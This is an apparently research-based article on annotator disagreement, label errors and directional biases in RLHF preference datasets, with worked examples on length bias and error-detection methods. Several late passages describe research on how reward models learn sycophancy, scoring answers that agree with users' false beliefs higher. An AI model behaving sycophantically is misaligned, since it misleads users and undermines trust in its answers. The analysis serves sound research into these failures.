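Reward models don't reliably separate these contested pairs from settled ones. A useful reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified the sharply contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When a contested pair was compared with another pair, ordinary Bradley-Terry models gave the contested pair the smaller gap slightly less than half the time, no better than chance. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response identified the contested pair more often, 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2.

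### Three psychiatrists

MultiPref's experts were generalists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists would agree more, using mental health as the subject. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it.

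The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

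The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD. Their scores differed from the average by 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although hallucinations were slightly more divisive in their figures.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different philosophy:

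- Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and tolerated responses that were safe but limited.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe answer so cold that the user closed the chat was a failure.
- Expert C looked for cultural context and applied the strictest standards overall, because a chatbot can't know who the user is or what support they have.

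These views explain the dispute over boundaries well. Expert C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, so 92% of responses got a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that Expert A gave a 4. More discussion of the rating scale might not have settled this, because the two disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users.

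It is less clear how far the result applies to preference pairs. If one psychiatrist scores two responses 4 and 5 and another scores them 2 and 3, both prefer the second response. Such differences in strictness lower the intraclass correlation without changing which response is preferred. On boundaries, Expert C would have called at least 85% of randomly chosen pairs a tie. A reward model's training data would record which response each psychiatrist preferred, but Jafari and colleagues don't report how often the psychiatrists ranked two responses in opposite orders.

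The correlation also falls when the responses are similar in quality, even if raters' scores are close. Average deviations of about half a point on a five-point scale are not very large.

The evidence for the three philosophies is weaker than the evidence for disagreement. Only one expert represents each philosophy, and each explained theirs only after rating. The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm factors. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but treats Expert C's average of 4.73 for severity as a sign that Expert C saw the most harm. If 5 was the best score, Expert C saw the least harm, which doesn't fit the paper's account of Expert C as a consistently strict rater.

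### Physicians, lawyers and other professionals

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, for which physicians marked whether a response met a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two graders would disagree on about 35% of cases by chance alone, and the equivalent kappa is roughly 0.36.

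Only 2.4% of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Most of the variation (82%) was specific to the case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it. A physician might still have a philosophy that matters only in certain cases. Since no physician judged the same case twice, Borgohain and Mariathas can't distinguish this from inconsistency.

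A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or unclear information, 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. Doctors can agree that a response should acknowledge an open question, but they may imagine different patients when the user's message leaves out something important. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

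Agreement among experts seems to depend as much on the question they are asked as on their qualifications. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. The same physicians agreed less about how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21.

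Agreement among lawyers varies over a similar range. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers scored AI answers to bar exam questions separately for facts, cited articles and analysis, and reached an alpha of 0.74. Annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) judged whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning, and their alpha was 0.10. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the interpretation the task requires.

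Three legal experts rated law exam answers from 0 to 10 for *LEXam* (2025). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. Differences in strictness lower kappa but not correlation, so the experts probably agreed more about which answers were better than about what scores they deserved. The same could be true of the psychiatrists.

The comparisons most like preference pairs come from *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. People who worked in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed 71% of the time, close to the 73% for OpenAI's hired labellers on summaries, although GDPval's tasks were far more complex. Programmers who ran both programs in BigCodeArena agreed on 83% of votes, perhaps because there is less room for disagreement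 when a program crashes.

Experts may also be unsure outside their specialty. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, rated the patients "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement was much higher on the other 19. Leaving out ties usually raises agreement, so this doesn't prove that specialty was the reason. But if the gastroenterologist had been forced to choose, those 22 doubtful answers would have been recorded as expert labels.

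### Evidence or authority?

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers can have reason to follow an annotator's label because it is evidence or because it has authority. A label is evidence if it gives developers a reason to believe something, such as that a dose is dangerous. It has authority if, like a vote, it gives them a reason to act whether or not it is evidence of anything. Knowledge makes an annotator's labels better evidence, but authority has to come from moral or practical norms, such as an agreement by developers to let annotators decide.

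The case for experts is strongest when one response contains a false claim that most readers would miss, such as the wrong number of US presidential electors. Someone who knows the correct number should overrule any number of annotators who don't. Neither the MultiPref nor the MT-Bench comparison checked whose labels were factually right, so their disagreement rates don't measure how many of these false claims experts catch.

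Experts also have a strong claim to be the right standard when their profession has an accepted one, such as for which symptoms need urgent care or which statute applies. A label is probably sound if several experts independently agree on it. If they split, breaking the tie with an extra vote can hide a real dispute.

Expertise helps less when a prompt lacks essential information. A doctor may know which facts are missing, but can't tell from the prompt whether the user is pregnant or takes other medicines. An expert might reasonably prefer the response that asks for the missing facts. If neither does, a "can't tell" label is more accurate than a forced choice.

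Expertise in a subject doesn't make someone a better judge of matters of taste, such as length, layout and literary style. An expert's label may even be worse evidence of what the user wants than a non-expert's. For example, a physicist might prefer a technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat that is useless to the beginner who asked the question.

Values are harder to separate from expertise, because experts know more about the consequences. A psychiatrist can provide evidence about whether repeated disclaimers drive people away from help, but how much of that risk to accept in exchange for less reliance on chatbots is a value judgment. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer support workers also have relevant experience, and that averaging expert scores amounts to choosing a policy nobody has stated. The three psychiatrists in their study all had professional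 standing, so it could not have determined which policy to choose.

Many preference pairs combine these questions, so developers could ask them separately. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts agreed 11% more about correctness when they assessed an answer point by point instead of giving it one score. Developers could split the dispute over boundaries in the same way. Any annotator can check whether a response reminds the user that it is an AI, and developers can then decide openly whether to require that reminder.

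## Can models find the wrong labels instead of experts?

Models can pick out labels worth checking, but the evidence doesn't support letting them correct those labels alone. When people reviewed 1,000 corrections that one automatic method proposed for a set of online comments, they agreed with only 41.5%. Researchers still use such methods because experts can relabel only a few hundred pairs in a typical study, while a model can score every pair in a dataset.

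### Reward models trained on the labels they check

The simplest method needs only the preference dataset. Researchers train a reward model on all the pairs, use it to score the same pairs, and suspect every label where the rejected response scores higher. The model's scores can contradict a label it was trained on because each pair has little influence on the model. If most similar pairs are labeled the opposite way, the scores will match those labels instead.

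Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they averaged the chosen response's lead over the ten models:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\left(r_{m,\text{chosen}} - r_{m,\text{rejected}}\right)$$

The chosen response's average lead over the rejected one was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response was "That's a tough one", and the rejected response gave a paragraph of sensible advice. The average lead was −5.86, and the label looks like a clear mistake. In another pair, a user asked for a running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user wanted. The average lead was almost exactly zero, and either label would be reasonable.

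To test the scores, Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by average lead and had GPT-4 label them in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% where the lead was near zero, and 95.6% in the highest group. But the lowest group is only about 3% of the held-out pairs. If agreement rose steadily from that group to the pairs near zero, GPT-4 would still have agreed with about 35% of all the labels that the reward models' scores contradicted.

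The 25% is a disagreement rate between reward models and crowdworkers, because GPT-4 isn't a human expert. The rate also depends on how long the models train. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training pairs kept rising after the first pass through the data, while accuracy on other pairs did not. With more training, a model memorises wrong labels along with right ones, so it flags fewer of the wrong ones. Yeh and colleagues' eight-model committee had the same problem.

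*RLTHF* used this rule with a single reward model to flip 20% of the labels in TL;DR and the 25% in HH-RLHF. The 20% is close to the error rate of roughly 17% implied by agreement among TL;DR's labellers, but the flipped labels aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

The researchers then used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all their experiments. They report nearly matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human effort, but a reward model had already revised the "human" labels in that comparison. Their evidence for the flips is that a chat model trained on the revised labels won more comparisons, as judged by another language model. At most, that suggests the right flips outweighed the wrong ones.

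### Estimating errors from similar texts

A second method compares each label with the labels of similar texts. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to several safety datasets, including the harmless part of HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-team data. The red-team data contains about 40,000 conversations scored for how harmful they were, and the researchers converted these scores to "harmless" or "harmful".

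The method uses a language model to turn each labelled text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program then finds the two nearest neighbours of each text and counts how often the three labels agree. The method treats the three labels as if three annotators had given them to one text, as in the three-annotator formula. This works only if the three texts really belong to the same class.

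From these counts, the program estimates a noise matrix, which gives the chance of each label for each true class. Zhu and colleagues' estimate for the red-team data was:

| True class | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Harmful | 18.7% | 81.3% |

Perfect labels would give 100% in the top left and bottom right cells. To see how the program can estimate the matrix without knowing any true classes, let $p$ be the true share of harmful texts. Let $a$ be the chance that a harmless text has the label "harmful", and $b$ the chance that a harmful text does. The chances that one text, two neighbours and three neighbours all have the label "harmful" are then

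$$c_1 = (1-p)a + pb$$
$$c_2 = (1-p)a^2 + pb^2$$
$$c_3 = (1-p)a^3 + pb^3$$

The program can count $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ in the data, which gives three equations with three unknowns. It solves them for $p$, $a$ and $b$, assuming that labels are right more often than wrong. For example, if half the texts were harmful, $a$ were 10% and $b$ were 80%, the counts would be 45%, 32.5% and 25.7%.

The matrix also determines how many labels to flag. In the example, 45 of every 100 texts are labelled "harmful", and 5 of those 45, or 11%, are really harmless. The program ranks these texts by how well their label matches their neighbours' labels and flags the lowest 11%. It then does the same for texts labelled "harmless".

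Zhu and colleagues' program flagged 12.4% of labels in the red-team data and 15.1% in the harmless part of HH-RLHF as wrong, but some of these errors probably came from how they prepared the data. They split the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. In one flagged exchange, a user wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The exchange is harmless by itself, but the "harmful" label probably described the rest of the conversation.

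Zhu and colleagues also split the HH-RLHF pairs, labelling the chosen conversation "harmless" and the rejected one "harmful". If both were harmful, one label had to be wrong, even if the crowdworker had compared them correctly. The first estimated matrix had about 50% in every cell, as if the labels were random. They blame the splitting. Another likely cause is that the two conversations in a pair always have opposite labels but usually differ only in the last response, so they will often be each other's nearest neighbours.

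In a separate run, they kept each pair together as one text and labelled it by which conversation was more harmful. The program flagged 5.4% of the pairs. This is the figure to compare with other estimates of preference errors, but it also has a problem, because swapping the order of the two conversations reverses the correct label without changing any words. Two very similar texts can therefore have opposite correct labels.

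### What people found when they checked

Zhu and colleagues ran their human check on toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 labels the program had flagged and 1,000 it had not. They rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones.

The researchers conclude that the program detects 69% of errors, since 415 of the 604 rejected labels were in the flagged group. But the two groups were the same size only in the sample. The program flagged just 4.82% of the dataset, so the results need weighting:

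| Group | Share of dataset | Labels people rejected | Contribution to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.82% | 41.5% | 2.0 points |
| Not flagged | 95.18% | 18.9% | 18.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 20.0% |

On these figures, the program would find only about a tenth of the errors in the dataset. Some of the 20% may reflect a change of standard. The original labels counted a comment as toxic if about 30% of raters did, and the in-house annotators may have been stricter or more lenient.

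Flipping all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and made 585 correct ones wrong. People agreed with 75% of the program's suggested changes from toxic to non-toxic, but with only 38% of those from non-toxic to toxic, which were far more common.

The flags are more useful for deciding what people should check first. Reviewing 100 flagged comments would uncover about 42 errors, compared with 20 in a random 100, so reviewers would need about half as many checks to find the same number. Zhu and colleagues estimate a saving of about 90% for finding toxic comments labelled non-toxic, but they assume such errors make up only 3% of the dataset.

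The estimated noise matrix for these labels is also hard to reconcile with the data. It implies that 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic comments are labeled "toxic". At least 29.7% of all comments would then have that label, but only 14% do. The researchers may have estimated the matrix on a more balanced sample, but it can't describe the dataset as a whole.

This human check didn't cover Anthropic's data, so the 12.4% for the red-team conversations and the 5.4% for HH-RLHF pairs are disagreement rates between a model and a person.

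### Language models guided by human examples

A third method brings in new human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used a small number of human labels to guide language models in checking the rest. The first stage works as follows:

1. A language model writes notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice is, and a guideline for judging it.
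2. People label a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it on the human labels. They then look for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction leads them to retrieve eight similar pairs, while a correct one with 90% confidence leads to only one.
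4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples, and the researchers combine the answers into one label.

Liu and colleagues repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. They then filtered the remaining pairs without further human work. They kept a pair if their best reward model scored the chosen response higher, and otherwise left the decision to the language models. A further filter kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-verified labels agreed with the label and either the language models or the best reward model did too.

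The researchers kept 26 million pairs and set aside the other 14 million, or 35%. All the pairs with original human labels went into the first stage, so nearly all of these 40 million had labels from elsewhere, presumably mostly from other models. The 35% is therefore largely a rate of disagreement between models, and is little evidence about human annotators.

Liu and colleagues' main evidence for the new labels is indirect. They trained reward models on the labels and averaged the models' scores on several benchmarks. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model. Language-model labelling scored 0.9 points higher when the prompts included similar human-labelled pairs. The human examples evidently helped, but these gains don't measure how often a person would confirm a flagged label.

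The quality of the human labels depended on how people worked. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the model's notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Careful checking seems to matter more than just having another person look. But people who read a language model's guideline before choosing may adopt its preferences, so these labels aren't fully independent of the models they guide.

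### When the model learns the annotators' bias

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a long and a short response. The long response is better in 60 pairs and the short one in 40. Annotators label the first 60 correctly, but they prefer longer responses, so they also choose the long response in 25 of the other 40. The dataset now has 85 labels for long responses, 25 of which are wrong, and 15 for short ones.

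If length is the only pattern that a reward model can learn from these pairs, it will score the long response about 1.7 points higher every time. It will then flag the 15 labels that favor the short response, all of which are correct, and miss all 25 wrong ones. Flipping the flagged labels would raise the number of errors from 25 to 40. Training ten reward models wouldn't help, because all ten would learn from the same labels.

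Now suppose the 25 errors are random and the better response always has some feature a model can recognise, such as answering the question. The model would learn that feature from the 75 correct labels and flag exactly the 25 wrong ones. The same method finds no errors in the other case, although the error rate is also 25%.

Real reward models learn many features at once, so most datasets will fall between these extremes. *RLTHF* gives two reasons why a reward model might score a chosen response low, neither of which means that the label is wrong. The pair may lack any strong feature, or its features may conflict with stronger ones from the rest of the data.

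Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest average leads, and it predicted other labels worse than chance. Wrong labels would have this effect, but so would the 15 correct labels in the length example. Those labels would teach a model to prefer short responses, so it would contradict 85% of the labels in the dataset. The pair about studying for a test is almost certainly mislabeled, but even that pair is ambiguous evidence, because a model that measured only length would have flagged it too.

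GPT-4's agreement with the flags is only a partly independent check, because language models used as judges often favour long responses themselves. *RLTHF* calls this bias well documented and prompts its judge to reward concise answers for that reason.

Comparing similar texts has the same weakness. If annotators consistently label mild insults harmless, a mild insult and its two neighbours will all be labelled harmless. The program will count that as agreement and underestimate the error rate.

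All these methods should therefore work best on isolated mistakes in easy pairs, where many similar pairs are labelled correctly. They are likely to miss mistakes that most annotators make, and factual errors that the model doesn't recognise, such as the wrong number of US presidential electors. A newer model may know the right number, but training it on labels that favour fluent answers could still lead it to score the fluent wrong answer higher. The methods can also wrongly flag an unusual but sincere preference.

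Repeating the process doesn't add the missing information. In *RLTHF*, five rounds of retraining without outside labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With a small batch of outside labels in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%, but those labels came from the dataset that a reward model had already revised.

Outside labels help most if they also cover pairs the model doesn't flag. In the length example, people who reviewed only the flagged labels would find all 15 correct and never see the 25 wrong ones.

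## How can random errors be told from directional ones?

Two datasets can have the same number of wrong labels and produce very different reward models. Suppose each has 10,000 preference pairs, and the longer response is better in 8,500 of them and worse in 1,500. Annotators mislabelled 1,000 pairs in each dataset. In the first, their errors were random, so they mislabelled a tenth of each group. In the second, they favoured longer responses, and all 1,000 errors were among the 1,500 pairs where the longer response is worse.

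| | Random errors | Directional errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels where the longer response is better (8,500 pairs) | 850 | 0 |
| Wrong labels where the longer response is worse (1,500 pairs) | 150 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 7,800 | 9,500 |

An audit that reports only the error rate would give the same result for both datasets. But in pairs where the longer response is worse, 90% of the labels are right in the first dataset and only 33% in the second.

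### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A to B, and $e$ the chance that the label then flips. A label can favour A because the annotator preferred A and nothing flipped, or because the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The observed preference for A is therefore

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses the same formula to simulate imperfect teachers. With $e$ at 10%, a 70% preference for A looks like 66%, a 90% preference looks like 82%, and an even split stays even. The preferred response stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half, but at one half every preference looks like 50%.

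The gaps between the reward model's scores shrink too, so the 0.85-point lead for a 70% preference becomes 0.66. The smaller gaps matter little for picking the best response, which only requires the reward model to put responses in the right order (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024).

The flip rate doesn't have to be the same for every pair. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which the best possible classifier stays the same although some cases are more likely to be mislabeled than others. In the formula above, each pair keeps its order if its $e$ is below one half, so annotators could mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones without reversing the order of any pair.

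This reassuring result depends on having enough data. Random flips at rate $e$ multiply the difference between two nearly equal preferences by $1-2e$, so measuring it equally well takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

It also depends on a flexible reward model, because labels with random flips don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Suppose A leads B by two points and B leads C by two. With 10% of labels flipped, the labels imply a lead of 1.42 points in each of these pairs. Those leads add up to about 2.83, but the labels imply that A leads C by only 2.05, so no set of scores matches all three. A model that can score each response separately can still rank A, B and C in the right order, but if it detects quality poorly, its scores may instead track some feature that is easier to detect.

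In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The chosen response's average scoring lead over the rejected one fell faster, halving at about 16% swaps for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels, so the actual error rates were higher than the swap rates. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 10% at random would bring the total to 26%.

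When Wu swapped half the labels, they no longer contained any information, but the scores' correlation with length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Such labels can't teach a preference for length, so the preference presumably came from the underlying language model or the training procedure. Random errors can therefore increase the effect of a bias that the model already had.

### Directional errors can reverse the order

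With directional errors, $e$ differs between pairs in a way that favours one feature. In the second dataset, $e$ is zero where the longer response is better and two thirds where the longer response is worse. A flexible reward model would learn to score the longer, worse response 0.69 points higher, because two thirds of the labels on those pairs favour it.

More data of the same kind would only confirm the reversal. In the 1,500 pairs, 67% of the labels favored the worse response, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. With a hundred times as many pairs, the margin would shrink to 0.24 points around the same 67%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) assumes unlimited data in its analysis of how labels teach a model to agree with users' false beliefs. The bias it describes is part of what the reward model correctly learns from the labels.

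A reward model's score for a response can be split into points for quality and points for length. With random errors, the better response wins 90% of labels whether or not it is longer, so the model gives it 2.2 points for quality and none for length. Now suppose the errors are directional, and the model gives the better response a 99% chance of winning when it is also longer. To also match the other 1,500 pairs, where the better response is not longer, the model would give about 2.0 points for quality and 2.6 for length.

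A weaker bias would not reverse these pairs but could reverse others. If annotators had mislabelled only 600 of the 1,500 pairs, the better response would win 60% of their labels, and the credits would be about 2.5 for quality and 2.1 for length. The longer of two equally good responses would lead by 2.1 points, and a longer response could also beat a shorter one that was slightly better.

Training the chat model on these scores can make it habitually favor responses with such leads, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, a lead of $\Delta r$ points multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the 0.69-point lead multiplies the odds of the longer, worse response against the better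 one by about a thousand. This can happen on any ordinary training prompt if the chat model can write both responses.

Even a small bias can grow this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work might make annotators favour emotionally validating responses. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a fifth of labels come from annotators in that state, whose preference for such responses rises by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then rises from 50% to 53%, which gives validating responses a lead of 0.12. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that lead would more than triple their relative odds. Nobody has shown that this bias exists in RLHF data.

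Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then generated several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses to choose from increased, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

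### Mistakes on close calls

Annotators make more mistakes on closely matched pairs, but the extra mistakes are directional only if they favour some feature. Experiments have given conflicting results on how harmful these mistakes are.

Li and colleagues used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, where a program can compute the correct label. One vision-language model mislabeled 46% of the comparisons in the pole task. A controller trained on its labels did far better than one trained on labels with the same share of uniform random flips, because most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. But when the researchers flipped labels on pairs whose learned scores were close, the results were generally worse than with uniform flips.

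Wu also found that label errors do more damage in close pairs. Swapping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those of the clearest 30% left it largely intact. However, Wu swapped every label in each group, which puts the group's error rate near 100%. Annotators who can't tell two responses apart would be wrong only about half the time, so errors from ordinary difficulty should do much less damage.

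These experiments also suggest that researchers can't diagnose the type of error from training results alone, so it is safer to examine the labels directly. Li and colleagues tried a method designed to filter out uniform random errors, and its performance on the other types varied by task. In some cases, feature-dependent errors did less harm than uniform ones at the same error rate.

### Compare two error rates

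The most direct test is to have experts relabel a random sample of pairs, then compare the error rate where the feature points to the worse response with the rate where it points to the better one. A sample of 200 pairs from either dataset would contain about 30 in which the longer response is worse. If errors were random, experts would find about 3 wrong labels among those 30 pairs and 17 among the other 170, or 10% in both groups. If errors were directional, they would find about 20 wrong labels among the 30 and 0 among the 170.

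Counting the direction of the corrections can make random errors look directional. In the sample with random errors, annotators made mistakes at the same rate whether the longer or the shorter response was better. But the longer response is usually better, so 17 of the 20 corrections would change the label from the shorter response to the longer one. An auditor might wrongly conclude from this that annotators were biased against length.

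Corrections can also go equally often in both directions when annotators are biased. If 9 of the 30 labels and 9 of the 170 were wrong, the counts would match, but annotators would have made mistakes on 30% of the pairs where length could mislead them and on only about 5% of the rest.

Grouping pairs by the original label causes the same problem. With random errors, 39% of the labels favoring the shorter response are wrong in the full dataset (850 of 2,200), compared with 2% of those favoring the longer one (150 of 7,800). The groups therefore have to depend on which response is really better. Pairs with responses of equal length belong in neither group, because only pairs that differ on a feature can teach the reward model to score it differently. Shapira and colleagues make this point about agreement with the user.

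A more serious problem is that experts make mistakes too. Suppose an expert mislabels a random 10% of pairs. Most of these mistakes will be in the 8,500 pairs where the longer response is better, because there are more of them. Each one makes the longer response seem worse and the original annotator seem to have wrongly preferred it. Random errors by both people can therefore look like a bias towards length.

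Two experts working separately can solve this. The first expert's labels determine each pair's group, and the second's determine whether the original annotator was wrong. The table shows the expected disagreement rates if each expert mislabels 10% of pairs at random. In each cell, the first figure is for pairs where the longer response seems worse, and the second is for the rest.

| Reference | Original errors random | Original errors directional |
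|---|---|---|
| An expert who is never wrong | 10% and 10% | 67% and 0% |
| One expert for both steps | 41% and 12% | 80% and 1% |
| Separate experts for the two steps | 18% and 18% | 43% and 11% |

When one fallible expert relabels each pair, random errors produce a gap almost as large as the one a real bias produces when two experts do. A re-annotation study with one expert label per pair could therefore easily report a length bias that isn't there.

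The sample must also contain enough pairs where the response with the feature is worse. Two hundred pairs are plenty to distinguish 20 errors in 30 such pairs from none in the other 170. But 3 errors in 30 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 26%, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed. If annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs where the longer response is worse and 8% of the others, researchers need about 630 random pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Errors in the experts' reference labels would raise that number.

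This test examines only the feature researchers choose. If annotators are actually influenced by bulleted lists, and long responses have more lists, the result will look like a length bias.

### Regress the corrections on several features

A regression can separate features that tend to occur together. For each relabelled pair, researchers measure how much more of each feature the worse response has than the better one, and call these differences $d_1$, $d_2$ and so on. They then fit

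$$P(\text{label wrong}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive $\beta$ for length means that labels are more often wrong when the worse response is longer, with the other features held constant. Random errors should give coefficients near zero. If labels are never wrong in one group, as in the directional dataset, the length coefficient grows without limit, so researchers have to add a penalty for large values. They also need separate experts to identify the better response and to check the label, for the same reason as before.

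Regressing the original labels is cheaper because it requires no experts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with features that a program finds automatically, so it can reveal ones that nobody thought to test. The program learns 32 features, each a recurring difference between the two responses in a pair, and a language model describes them in words. A regression then estimates how each feature relates to annotators' choices, controlling for length.

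But a preference isn't necessarily an error. If every label in the 10,000 pairs were right, annotators would still have chosen the longer response 85% of the time, and the regression would show a strong preference for length. Movva and colleagues also warn that their features may not cause annotators' choices, although a reward model can learn them anyway. And researchers can't detect a preference for a feature if the responses in a dataset never differ on it.

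*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to regressing corrections on response features. It used GPT-4 Turbo to mark 19 features in the responses of HH-RLHF, then tested which ones predicted that a reward model's ranking would differ from the human label. The two differed more often when the chosen response had undesirable features, such as sexually explicit content, or the rejected one had desirable features. That pattern could point to labelling mistakes, but the coefficients also reflect the reward model's own biases, because its rankings are the reference.

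GPT-4 Turbo's judgments somewhat support the idea that the labels were wrong. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model also agreed, both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness, though they could also share a bias.

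The number of wrong labels limits how many features researchers can include. A common rule of thumb is at least ten wrong labels per feature. A sample of 200 pairs with a 10% error rate has 20 wrong labels, enough for two features. At that error rate, testing all 32 of Movva and colleagues' features would take about 3,200 pairs. Researchers should also use a stricter significance level, because at the usual 5%, one or two of 32 irrelevant features would appear significant by chance. Even then, the effects of two features that nearly always occur together, such as length and detail, will be hard to separate.

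### Ask more annotators

Independent random errors become rarer when more people label each pair and the majority decides. If annotators are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 5%.

In the dataset with random errors, taking the majority vote of five annotators per pair would reduce the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to about 86. Errors from a shared bias don't shrink like this. If every annotator mislabels the same 1,000 pairs, all 1,000 labels stay wrong. If each annotator has a two-in-three chance of mislabeling any of the 1,500 pairs, the majority will be wrong on 79% of them, and the number of wrong labels will rise to about 1,185.

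Researchers can use this as a test by having several people relabel the same pairs and checking how the majority's error rate changes as they add votes. They need each person's label and a reliable reference to count errors against. A few hundred pairs with five labels each would be enough to see a drop from 10% to about 1%. Errors that remain may come from a shared bias or from pairs that are difficult for everyone, and researchers would have to combine this test with one of the others to tell which.

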